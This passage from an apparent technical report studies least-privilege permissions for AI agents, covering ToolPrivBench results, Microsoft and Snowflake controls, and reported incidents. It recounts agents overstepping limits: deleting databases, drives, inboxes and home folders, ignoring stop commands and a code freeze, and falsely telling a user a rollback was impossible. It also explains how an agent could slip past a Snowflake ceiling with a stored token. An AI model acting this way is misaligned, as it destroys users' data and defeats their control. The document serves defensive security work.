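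The rerun of ToolPrivBench tested one part of the idea, whether a model makes better choices when it can see what each tool costs. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to follow least privilege, and the two together. Nothing enforced the labels. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model with the largest rise in tasks completed without a higher-privilege tool:

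| What the model received | Higher privilege before trying all standard tools | Higher privilege at any point | Completed without higher privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Cost labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved the hasty choices, but the model still usually used a powerful tool after trying the standard ones. The instruction to retry at the same level changed the outcome much more. Labels with irrelevant information, such as a response time, did not reduce hasty choices in any of the eight models, so the content of the cost labels does seem to matter. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both the instruction and the labels.

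Even in the best result here, the agent used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios, so visible costs can't replace enforcement. They might still reduce how many requests the system has to refuse. The rerun didn't give the agent a budget it could exhaust, which is the part of the proposal most likely to change its behaviour.

The main difficulty is that the issuer has to know every route by which the agent can act. It can count against the agent's budget, and withdraw, only the permissions it has issued. Stored keys, a logged-in browser and an MCP server with its own token would not appear in the budget, so the agent could appear to use little authority while relying on access it inherited. Parkinson and colleagues call knowing every route their most demanding assumption and treat the accounting as an open research problem.

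A budget also limits exposure more than harm, because an agent can copy a private file in seconds, long before a loan uses much of the budget. The proposal therefore puts irreversible actions under a fixed ban or requires approval for each use. The forbidden combination will also block some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public repository, so the owner would have to make exceptions for them.

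### From benchmarks to real desktops

Researchers could measure over-privilege in the September evaluation and in ToolPrivBench because they had built the tasks and knew which permissions each one needed. Nobody has a list of the permissions needed for the requests people make at work. A company can log which permissions an agent held and which it used, but the log doesn't show which ones the task needed, because an agent may use a permission unnecessarily or reasonably hold one that it ends up not using.

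Real tools are also much harder to label than the six in ToolPrivBench, which differ clearly in power. A coding agent's most useful tool is often the command line, where permission to run commands covers both listing a folder and erasing it. A single rating from 1 to 10 can't describe both. There are already tens of thousands of MCP servers, according to a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, and a tool's maker might understate its privileges so that it gets used more.

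When a tool fails in ToolPrivBench's scripted tasks, a second attempt always works, so moving to a more powerful tool is always a mistake. On an employee's laptop, the standard tool may be broken all day or lack a needed feature, and then the agent is right to ask for more access. An agent trained to perform well on the benchmark might keep retrying when it should ask. The benchmark's five turns also leave little time for permissions to accumulate gradually, as they could over an afternoon.

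Results from attack tests have a similar limit. Even if a system stops every attack in a published collection, those attacks were written without knowledge of its rules. Someone who wants a particular company's data can study the policy first and look for a permitted action that would expose the data.

If an agent lacked a permission in 23% of tasks, an employee who gave it 20 tasks a day would face four or five interruptions daily. She might handle them well, or she might ask the administrator for a broader role within a week, and the agent would again have more access than its tasks require. A trial in a real office could compare teams with and without task-based permissions over several months, and record how long agents hold each permission, how many tasks fail for lack of one, and how many exceptions are still in force at the end.

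## Setting and withdrawing permissions across a company

An administrator who gives an employee's agent a broader role has to apply the change to the right laptops and remember to reverse it later. Companies do this with central management software, usually without seeing the agent's individual tasks. They first identify the agent and assign it a policy, then combine that policy with the developer's rules, record what the agent does, and eventually end its access.

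### Why an agent needs its own identity

Suppose the employee in the invoice example has an agent that opens 300 invoices on a company file server at two in the morning. If the agent uses her login, the server's log shows that she opened them. An investigator can't tell from the log whether she was working late or a hidden instruction had misled the agent.

If an agent shares an employee's login, the server can't block the agent from folders the employee can open. If the company disables the account to stop the agent, the employee can't work either. With a separate identity, the agent can have fewer rights than the employee, and the company can disable it without interrupting her work.

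Many companies don't set an agent's permissions separately from those of the employee who uses it. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that IT leaders surveyed by Delinea, which sells access-control software, said they used an employee's existing permissions to limit her agent's access. Those permissions may include some left over from a job she held years ago.

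Michael Scott, head of security at the data-access company Immuta, wants companies to treat agents as "lower-trust identities" with less access than their users. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he argues that an agent may complete a task in a way nobody expected when granting its permissions. Immuta would benefit if companies followed this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on its products.

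One agent may work for several people. If a finance team's agent had the combined rights of everyone on the team, a trainee could ask it for salary figures that only the manager may see. The agent would then be a confused deputy. To prevent this, the company has to check which agent made each request and for whom.

When an agent hands part of its task to another agent, Scott thinks the second agent should get only the access it needs for that part. He also warns that a log may show only that a service account (an account for software) opened sensitive data, so the security team can't tell who authorised the access or why.

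Microsoft has introduced an Agent ID for Windows, separate from the user's ID, so that a company can audit the agent's actions. An agent in a session container has its own account, which can be local to the computer or come from Entra, Microsoft's service for company logins. According to Microsoft, Windows attributes everything in the container to that account. If an agent runs in the employee's own session, Microsoft says Windows can tag the agent's processes and access tokens instead. A tag helps investigators, but doesn't by itself remove any of the employee's rights from the agent.

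A local account normally doesn't work on the company's other servers. To open a file on one of them, the agent needs an identity that the server accepts. If the company hasn't created one for it, the agent will probably use the employee's login.

Scott is sceptical of vendors who suggest that managing an agent's identity is enough to make it secure. He would ask them to show whether their product prevents a properly identified agent from accessing data its task doesn't need, or only reports the access afterwards.

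### What Microsoft's tools can enforce

Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) advises IT departments to find out which agents their employees use, decide how to handle each one and apply suitable controls. For this work, Intune manages the computers, Entra manages identities, and Agent 365 brings together information and controls for a company's agents. Agent 365 became generally available in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

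At first, Microsoft's preview could detect and block only one local agent, OpenClaw, and only on Windows computers enrolled in Intune. By 24 November, administrators could manage and monitor 40 local agents, according to *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026). But a list of known products would probably still miss a script that an employee wrote herself to connect a model to her files.

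At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced a public preview of an Intune policy that marks a Windows computer as noncompliant if it runs a banned agent. Entra can then block the computer from company resources until the employee removes the agent. Administrators identify the agent by its MSI product code, an identifier in one common type of Windows installer. An agent installed another way, such as with a programmer's package manager, has no such code, so the policy would presumably miss it.

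Microsoft also offers Intune settings against OpenClaw that interfere with software local agents commonly need. They restrict outbound connections from Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and put controls on the Windows Subsystem for Linux. HTMD Blog's *New Local AI Agent Security Baseline in MS Intune* reports Microsoft's warning that these settings may not block every way of running an agent and may affect legitimate programs. They could easily disrupt the work of a company's web developers, many of whom use Node.js every day.

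Intune policies can set limits on MXC containers for agents that a company approves. Two days after the stable release of MXC, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that these policies were coming "soon". By the Ignite conference, Microsoft was rolling them out for supported agents, with limits on files and network access, but was still expanding their coverage and enforcement.

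The policies don't cover an agent process that a developer leaves outside the container. According to Clubic, the planned administrator limits will apply to process containers on Windows 11, so a company with Macs would need another way to manage them, even though MXC works on macOS.

| Control | What it does | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of local agents | Lets administrators manage and monitor 40 agents | Described on 24 November | Nair |
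| Software compliance policy | Helps block a computer with a banned agent from company resources | Public preview in November | Microsoft |
| MXC policies in Intune | Limit files and network access in containers | Rolling out in November for supported agents | Microsoft |
| Blocking by Defender | Stops a coding agent that behaves maliciously | Preview planned for June | Microsoft |
| Entra identity for local agents | Helps distinguish the agent's activity from the employee's | Announced in October as coming soon | *Microsoft Execution Containers* |
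| Dynamic Agent Permissions | Adjusts access to the agent's task, current risk and company policy | Announced in October | The Indian Express |

The last control resembles the research on fitting permissions to a task. Microsoft says it can contain a risky agent without locking out the employee, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. The system must estimate the risk from signals such as the agent's activity and the data involved. A wrong estimate could leave a dangerous agent running or stop a harmless one, and the announcement gives no error rates.

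### When the developer and the administrator disagree

Developers and administrators will often set different policies, because a developer knows which files a program needs to run and an administrator knows which files the company wants to protect. For example, a developer's policy might let an agent read the Invoices folder and connect to any website. The administrator's policy might let agents read everything in `C:\Work`, including a payroll folder, but connect only to the company's servers.

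Software could allow whatever either of the two policies permits (their union), apply only the administrator's policy, or allow only what both policies permit (their intersection).

| Request | Developer | Administrator | Union | Administrator's policy alone | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 412 | Allows | Allows | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open the payroll folder | Refuses | Allows | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
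| Send a file to an outside website | Allows | Refuses | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

Allowing only what both people permit (the intersection) is the safest of the three ways to combine their permissions, because neither person can undo the other's limits. Allowing anything that either person permits (the union) is the least safe, and Cursor combines its lists of extra writable folders this way.

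Clubic reports that administrators will be able to limit MXC containers independently of the developer's permissions, and Microsoft wants administrators' policies to stay in effect. Both statements suggest that a developer can't override the company, but they leave open whether an administrator can accidentally grant something the developer left out. A company can find out by testing a request like the one for the payroll folder.

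An intersection can also leave an agent without something it needs. When a new version of the agent starts using a cache folder, the developer will add that folder to the agent's policy. If the company's policy leaves it out, the agent may fail on every laptop the same morning. Employees may assume the update is faulty, because they can't tell from "access denied" which policy blocked the agent. Testing each new version on a few laptops first would catch most of these failures.

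An administrator with thousands of employees can't write a policy for each task. She can more realistically set the maximum permissions any agent may have and let developers and users choose narrower limits.

### Why a limit on the laptop does not bind a remote service

The employee now asks the agent to compare the September invoices with the payment records, which the company keeps in Snowflake, a cloud database service. The agent needs to connect to Snowflake, so the administrator adds Snowflake's address to the laptop's network policy.

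As with a remote MCP server, that policy can allow or refuse the connection but can't control what the agent does afterwards. The connection is encrypted, so an ordinary network rule can't distinguish a command that reads a payment from one that deletes the whole table. Snowflake runs the command on its own servers and checks only whether the login has the necessary rights. If the agent uses the employee's login, it can change or delete anything she can.

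A read-only path on the laptop doesn't protect the payment records, because they aren't stored there. The agent may also run on a cloud PC or another company's server and log in as the employee, in which case the laptop's policy doesn't apply to it. The database therefore needs its own enforcement point.

### Snowflake's ceiling for agent sessions

Snowflake uses role-based access control, in which a company gives rights to roles and assigns the roles to people. The company could create a second set of roles for agents, but would then have to keep both sets up to date. According to Snowflake, administrators had no built-in way to give agents fewer rights than their users without rebuilding the roles or breaking the users' logins.

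Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) announced an alternative on 3 September. A Restricted Session Scope is a ceiling that applies only while an agent is active, and it never adds to the user's rights. If U is the set of rights that the user has through her roles and C is the ceiling, the agent's effective rights are

E = U ∩ C.

In an example from Snowflake, the ceiling lets agents read data throughout the company's account but write only to a separate database for experiments, called a sandbox. It also blocks several administrative roles and a data-governance role. The last of these reveals personal details, which Snowflake otherwise masks. If the employee has the governance role, can edit payment records and can write to the sandbox database, her agent's requests would turn out as follows:

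| Request | Employee's rights (U) | Ceiling (C) | Agent (U ∩ C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read September payments | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Correct a payment record | Yes | No | Refused |
| Create a comparison table in the sandbox database | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Reveal masked personal details through the governance role | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read salaries, which her roles don't cover | No | Yes | Refused |

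The employee can still correct the payment herself, because the ceiling doesn't apply to her own sessions. The ceiling would permit the salary request, but the request fails because she doesn't have the right it requires and so can't pass it on.

An administrator can apply a ceiling to the whole account or to one user. Users of CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent, can also restrict a single session. The employee could, for example, make the session read-only before letting the agent work without approval prompts. If she adds a limit S, E = U ∩ C ∩ S. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* confirms that Snowflake enforces the intersection when an administrator's limit and a user's limit both apply.

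Some companies that tried the feature before its release started with a built-in read-only scope, observed their agents, and then wrote a narrower or more useful scope. Others let agents read everywhere but write only to a sandbox database. Like a read-only folder, this setup protects records from damage but doesn't keep them secret.

Administrators should also test the built-in scopes before relying on them. Classmethod compares three of them and points out that Snowflake's documentation is inconsistent about one, which allows reading data and using AI features. The main text can be read as also letting agents run customer-written functions, but the formal definition doesn't include this.

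Some stored programs run with the rights of the person who created them, and Snowflake's example ceiling lets agents run programs throughout the account. An administrator should therefore check that an agent can't use a stored program to change a table the agent isn't allowed to write to.

A ceiling can't change during a session. Snowflake's *CREATE RESTRICTED SESSION SCOPE* states that a scope stays fixed for the life of the session, and that later changes affect only new agent activity. This prevents anyone from loosening the ceiling while an agent is working. But an administrator who finds the ceiling too generous has to tighten it and also end any sessions already running under it.

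### How the service knows that an agent is there

The ceiling works only if Snowflake knows that an agent is using the session. Snowflake recognises its own agents and connections through its MCP integrations. Outside agents can log in through a special type of account, or through an OAuth connection that the company has marked as belonging to an agent. (OAuth is a standard that lets a program use an account without receiving the password.)

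Snowflake's *Agent identity* explains that a program using only a programmatic access token, a long-lived credential for scripts, isn't treated as an agent unless it also identifies itself in a supported way. Suppose the employee saved such a token in a settings file on her laptop, and her agent finds it. If the agent logs in with the token alone, it gets all the token's rights without having to disguise itself, because the token was never linked to an agent and Snowflake applies no ceiling. An agent working in the employee's signed-in browser would probably look like her to Snowflake too.

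The company can reduce this risk by removing old tokens and keeping new ones out of folders that the agent may read. It could also block tokens for people who don't need them. The local policy is still useful here because it can keep the agent away from a credential that would let it get around the ceiling on the server.

For agents that act for a user, Snowflake also supports a separate token for each task. The application that requests the token should attach a scope to it, and an administrator can set a limit that the application can't loosen. Setting that limit is safer than trusting every application to choose a suitable one, but the application must still request the right kind of token.

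Snowflake's logs use the same identification to show which agent ran each query and what data it accessed. Companies can also write data rules that hide sensitive values whenever an agent is active. If Snowflake mistakes an agent for a person, the ceiling, the log entry and the data rule all fail. A company shouldn't protect its most sensitive tables only with controls that depend on a program identifying itself. It could also limit the employee's own rights to those tables or require a second person to approve changes.

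### Access that outlasts the task

When the comparison is finished, the agent no longer needs the payment records, so the company should revoke the agent's token, end its open session, and remove any folder or role added for the task. If the company only revokes the token, the open session may continue. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end a session.

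In Delinea's 2026 survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some revoked access on a schedule or waited for an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools.

Access that is removed only at audits can last far longer than the task that required it. If a company removes unused access every 90 days, and people grant access evenly over that period, each grant lasts 45 days on average, about 6,500 times as long as a ten-minute task needs. An attacker who misleads the agent during those weeks can use the payment records even if the agent's current task has nothing to do with them.

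Leftover access is also hard to find if nobody recorded who granted it. Only 36% of the IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. Business teams and employees sometimes connect tools without telling the IT department. When one of these employees leaves, the company may close her account but miss a connection she set up under another account.

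Written rules don't seem to solve the problem. In the same survey, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had a formal policy on the data AI tools could access, but only about 51% of organisations checked access against the policy in real time. Fewer than one in five noticed the most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening. Among employees, 76% said they had bypassed the approval process for using AI tools on work systems.

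These figures need some caution because Delinea sells products that remove and monitor access, so it benefits from results that make leftover access look common. Help Net Security's article doesn't give the survey's dates or number of respondents. The answers also describe what people believed about their organisations, and an IT leader may not know about every automatic process or connected tool.

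Exame reported in October 2026 that 66% of 1,250 professionals surveyed by PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, had used AI tools against company policy. All worked at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. In a random sample of that size, chance would shift the result by only about 3 percentage points either way, but how PagerDuty found its respondents could affect the result more. The question covered AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many people had given an unapproved agent access to their files.

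Two surveys by software vendors can't establish how much leftover access a typical company has. A company can measure its own directly by listing every active credential that belongs to an agent and when each was last used. Credentials that no agent has used for a month are good candidates for removal, although agents may still need some of them for annual tasks.

### What public bodies advise

In March 2026, China's national cybersecurity response centre, CNCERT, issued an urgent warning about the AI agent OpenClaw. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that CNCERT was concerned because OpenClaw combined weak default settings with extensive system permissions. An attacker who manipulated the agent could expose passwords and confidential business data, with particular risks for sectors such as finance and energy.

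CERT-FR, the incident-response centre of France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, went further in a bulletin on 13 April. According to MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026), the bulletin (CERTFR-2026-ACT-016) advises against any use of an autonomous personal assistant on workstations until the product is stable and proven. It names OpenClaw and Claude Cowork. MacSouverain therefore describes the advice as a judgement made at that date rather than a permanent ban.

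The French bulletin also recommends least privilege, sandboxes and human approval before an agent acts on the system. Claude Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which is a fairly strong sandbox. But a virtual machine can't protect the folders and accounts that a user connects to it, so least privilege and human approval still matter.

The bulletin doesn't mention coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. MacSouverain argues that the bulletin's conditions should also apply to Claude Code, because Claude Code can reach the same files, command line and network. This seems right for permissions, because a company that bans only the two products named in the bulletin could leave other agents with the same access.

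If the survey figures are even roughly right, many employees will use a tool they find helpful even if the company has not approved it. A company that follows the French advice therefore needs a way to detect the banned agents. The ban will probably work better if the company also offers employees an approved agent with narrow permissions.

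## Data losses on users' machines and the limits that would have prevented them

In 2025 and 2026, users reported that agents from several developers had deleted their files, emails or databases. Five of the better-documented cases involved Replit, Google's Antigravity, OpenClaw, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. In each case the person affected described the loss publicly, and Replit and OpenAI also made statements.

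Reported incidents are a selected sample, and they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A story spreads more easily when the user is well known or the agent generated a dramatic apology. Deletions are also easier to notice than disclosures, which may be why all five cases are deletions. The best-known dispute about exposed data, over whether Muse read Jason Aten's messages, remains unresolved. Agents also left test environments at AI laboratories, including OpenAI, in 2026, but this happened during security evaluations, not everyday work.

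### Instructions in place of permissions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software on Replit's servers. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. According to his posts, which LatestLY (2025) reproduces, the agent still deleted the entire production database, which held the live data. Development normally needs only a separate database with test data, and during a freeze the agent didn't need to write to either database.

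The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and suspected the agent had made up its answer. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically. Fortune also lists better rollbacks and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Tom's Hardware also expected the code freeze to hold in future. Each of these changes would replace an instruction to the model with a limit outside the model.

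Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, also relied on an instruction. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to check her main inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a test inbox. It deleted more than 200 emails from the real one, according to TechBriefly (2026). HackerNoon (2026) reports that she typed several commands to stop, the last in capitals, and the agent kept going. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and end its processes.

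Yue's task required only reading. Mail services such as Gmail can let a program read messages but not delete them, and with that access the agent could still have made every suggestion she wanted. She might have needed to grant more access after approving the list, but she could then have limited the agent to the messages on it.

A stop control that didn't depend on the model would also have helped. If Yue could have used her phone to revoke the agent's access to her mail, its failure to follow her messages would have mattered much less. HackerNoon describes the emails as "bulk-trashed", which suggests that they went to a trash folder and she could restore them, but it is unclear whether she did.

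### Clean-up commands with a whole account's access

In late 2025, a photographer and graphic designer known as Tassos M was using Antigravity, Google's coding environment with a built-in agent, to build a small application that would sort his photos by rating. Windows Central reports that he asked the agent to clear a server's cache so that the server could restart. The agent used a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, but ran it on the top level of the D: drive instead of the project's cache folder. *Incident 1433* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, states that he lost everything on the drive and that his attempts at recovery largely failed.

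The agent needed to delete one folder but could delete almost everything on the drive. Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without his input. He accepted part of the blame, but argued that responsibility is shared if a tool can issue a catastrophic command. His point is fair, because someone who builds a photo sorter with an agent's help may not know what a command line can do to a drive, and Google could have confined deletions to the project folder by default. In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a July post on Google's developer forum, another user reported that Antigravity had wiped a C: drive.

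That same month, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, deleted the home folder on a Mac belonging to Matt Shumer, the head of the AI start-up OthersideAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) quotes his post and similar ones from two developers, Bruno Lemos and Joey Kudish. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Shumer had given the agent a clean-up task. The task required deleting some files, but not the whole home folder.

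OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of such deletions. Willison (2026) quotes the explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The environment variable HOME stores the home folder's location. In the usual case, the model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux doesn't explain how the two folders got mixed up. The change may have applied to one command but not the next, because an environment variable changes only for the process that sets it and any processes it starts.

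Sottiaux wrote that the deletions occurred "most commonly" when users had turned on Full Access mode and ran Codex without its sandbox or its automatic reviewer. Vaughan claims that no reported deletion happened with the sandbox or the approval prompts on. Even if he is right, that count alone is weak evidence that the sandbox prevents deletions. If 95% of all sessions ran without a sandbox and the sandbox had no effect, ten independent deletions would still have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of all happening outside it. The way a sandbox works is better evidence. One that lets commands write only to the project and a temporary folder would block deletion of the home folder, whatever value HOME had. In Microsoft's desktop demonstration, a sandbox blocked a very similar deletion.

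It is harder to say whether a reasonable user would have kept the sandbox on. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says he turned on Full Access because the sandboxed agent couldn't create files without running Python scripts. He later found about 240 GB missing from his D: drive. Another user asked Codex to delete unneeded files in a project and lost about 700 GB from the C: drive. He noticed only when the agent began to report "permission denied" for some application files, so ordinary file permissions stopped part of the deletion. He was using an earlier model, GPT Codex 5.4, which suggests the problem didn't begin with GPT-5.6.

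Even people who know the risk may underestimate it. HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, citing The Register, reports that Lemos had defended GPT-5.6 Sol to his colleagues and blamed Shumer for using Full Access. A few hours later, the model deleted Lemos's own production database. Vaughan attributes the loss to "destructive integration tests" that the model ran without being asked. A login that worked only on a test database would have prevented both this loss and Lemkin's a year earlier.

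The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the file deletions extremely rare, and that its documentation had warned that the model might take destructive actions instead of asking the user, and that instructions to be especially persistent made this worse. OpenAI promised further safeguards, and by August, Codex checked the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). This check should catch this mistake, but probably not every deletion that a sandbox would block.

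### When the task needs the data that is lost

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law and his entire current syllabus, Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies online.

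A narrower scope could have reduced this loss. If the page numbers were only in the syllabus, Claude didn't need to change the lecture notes, and making their path read-only would have protected them. But Claude needed write permission to renumber the syllabus, so it could still have destroyed that file even if the permissions it was granted (G) had exactly matched the permissions it needed (N).

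A policy that allows changes but refuses deletions would still let an agent erase text by overwriting a document with an empty one. The policy would also stop programs such as Excel from saving normally. An approval prompt would help only if it showed what the agent was about to do. Baude would have approved "edit the syllabus", since he had asked for that, but would presumably have refused "delete the syllabus".

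| Incident | Read-only path | Interface limit | Task-fitted scope | Approval prompt | Would a reasonable user have set the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, production database | Not on files; a read-only database login would have worked | No | Yes, with access only to a test database | Yes, if it named the live database | He wanted one, but relied on an instruction; Replit was better placed to set it |
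| Antigravity, D: drive | Yes, on everything outside the project | No | Yes, with deletion only in the cache folder | Probably, if he understood the command | Perhaps not; a safer default would have been more reliable |
| OpenClaw, main inbox | Not on files; a read-only mail permission would have worked | Probably not | Yes, with permission only to read mail | Yes, if the mail tool enforced it | Yes; she had already asked the agent to wait |
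| Codex, home folder | Yes, on everything outside the work area | No | Yes, with deletion only where the task needed it | Possibly, but the command might show only a variable's name | Many would, but some turn the sandbox off because it hinders their work |
| Claude, syllabus and notes | Only for files the task didn't change | No | Only for files the task didn't change | Only if it distinguished deleting from editing | Unlikely for a job as small as renumbering pages |

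Limiting each agent to the access its task needed would have prevented four of the five losses. A rough limit such as "only this project" or "only read the mail" would have been enough in those four cases, and setting one is much easier than predicting 15 separate permissions from a sentence, a task on which the systems tested in September still made many mistakes. Limits on the screen, clipboard and browser would have helped little, because most of these agents worked through commands or a direct connection to the data. Approval prompts could have prevented most of the losses, but only if the user read them, and people who approve prompts all day may not.

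### Snapshots, version history, working copies and delayed deletion

Users need a way to undo changes to the data an agent has to edit. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* advises people who grant broad permissions to also keep robust backups. There are several kinds of backup, and two of them failed in the reported incidents.

A snapshot records the state of a disk, folder or database at one moment. It usually takes little time and space, because the system stores only what changes afterwards. If a computer takes a snapshot every hour, an accident destroys half an hour of work on average. Taking one just before the agent starts is better, because the user then loses nothing from before the task.

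Restoring a snapshot also removes any good changes made since it was taken. Replit's rollback removes, among other things, edits by the user and the agent, database changes and the conversation with the agent, according to a description quoted by The Stack (2025). If customers have placed orders since the last snapshot, rolling back the live database loses those orders. A company can avoid this by restoring the snapshot as a second database and copying only the missing records into the live one, though this takes longer.

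Version history keeps earlier versions of each file, so the user can restore one document without changing the others. It suited Baude's case because only some files were missing. A synchronised folder copies a deletion to every connected device, so the user can recover the file only if the service also keeps old versions or deleted files, usually for a limited time.

Git, which programmers often use for version history, normally stores that history in a hidden folder inside the project, where an agent may be able to delete it too. A developer found this out in September 2026, when Claude Code removed about 48,000 of his files. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but not recover the contents. A recent copy on GitHub would have survived, but TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the developer admitted he had not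 been using GitHub properly.

This developer told the agent to make working copies of his files, repair and test those, and leave the originals alone. With a working copy, the user can inspect the result before replacing anything, and if the copy is ruined, only the agent's work is lost. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. In the last one, the copied test environment contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that lead to another place on the disk, and these led back to the live files. When the agent cleared out the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted the originals.

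The clean-up deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It removed more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to stop it in time. Again, the instruction to leave the originals alone depended on the agent, which had misunderstood the folders. If Windows had also enforced a read-only rule on the originals, it should have refused the deletions, because it checks permissions on the real file even when a program reaches it through a junction. A working copy is therefore much safer if the agent has no permission to change the original.

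Delayed deletion puts a removed file in a holding area and erases it only after some days. Mail services do this with their trash folders, and desktop systems do it when a person deletes a file with the mouse. Deletion commands usually skip the recycle bin, as the one run on Tassos's computer did. An agent could instead have a delete tool that moves files to a holding folder, which only a person may empty. This would have changed little about the agent's work, and Tassos could have restored the whole drive. The held files still use disk space, so an agent asked to free up space would fail until someone emptied the folder. Delayed deletion also doesn't protect a file that the agent overwrites.

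None of these measures is reliable if the agent can also change or delete the stored copies. An agent that runs under the user's account inherits access to a backup disk that is always connected and to any cloud account whose login is saved on the laptop. It is safest to have a separate account or service make the copies and to give the agent no permission to change them.

The copies also have to exist before the accident. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, lost a 700 GB home folder in August 2026 while Claude was testing a script for safely deleting temporary files. The test correctly flagged the home folder as dangerous to delete, but the step that tidied up after the test used the same variable name and deleted the folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had no daily backup but recovered most of the data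 from Git, session logs and other traces. Such a test should run in a sandbox containing only a made-up home folder.

Recovery takes time even with a complete backup. Downloading 700 GB at 100 megabits a second takes about 16 hours, and the user then has to check that the programs still work. Preventing the deletion usually takes less work, so having a backup is not a good reason to give an agent access to the whole disk.

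### What a backup cannot undo

A backup restores what the user had, but it can't take back what someone else has received. If an agent emails an employee's invoices to a stranger, both of them now have copies. The employee can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but she has no such remedy for a leaked salary, medical record or secret supplier price.

According to HotNews.ro, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 assigns severity level 3 to behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. Its examples include both deleting data from cloud storage without approval and uploading potentially sensitive data, such as source code, credentials or personal details, to unapproved services. In OpenAI's simulations before release, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. A backup would help with the deletions but not the uploads.

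Some actions outside the computer also can't be reversed. If the accounts program has already sent a payment to a false account number in the September report, restoring last week's copy of the report doesn't bring the money back.

Undo also depends on someone noticing the damage. Tassos and Shumer noticed almost at once because so much was missing. A single wrong total in a report might go unnoticed for two months, and if the service keeps old versions for 30 days, the correct figure will be gone by then. The employee should therefore compare the new version with the old one before she accepts an agent's work. This is quick for a report but slow for a folder of 10,000 files.

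Stored versions can also expose confidential information. If an employee removes a salary figure from a report before sharing it with an agent, the figure may still be in the file's history. An agent with access to that history can read the figure, so the policy should prevent agents from reading old versions as well as changing them.

For many office tasks, the employee can therefore be freer in letting an agent change files whose earlier versions are stored safely elsewhere than in letting it read or send confidential files.
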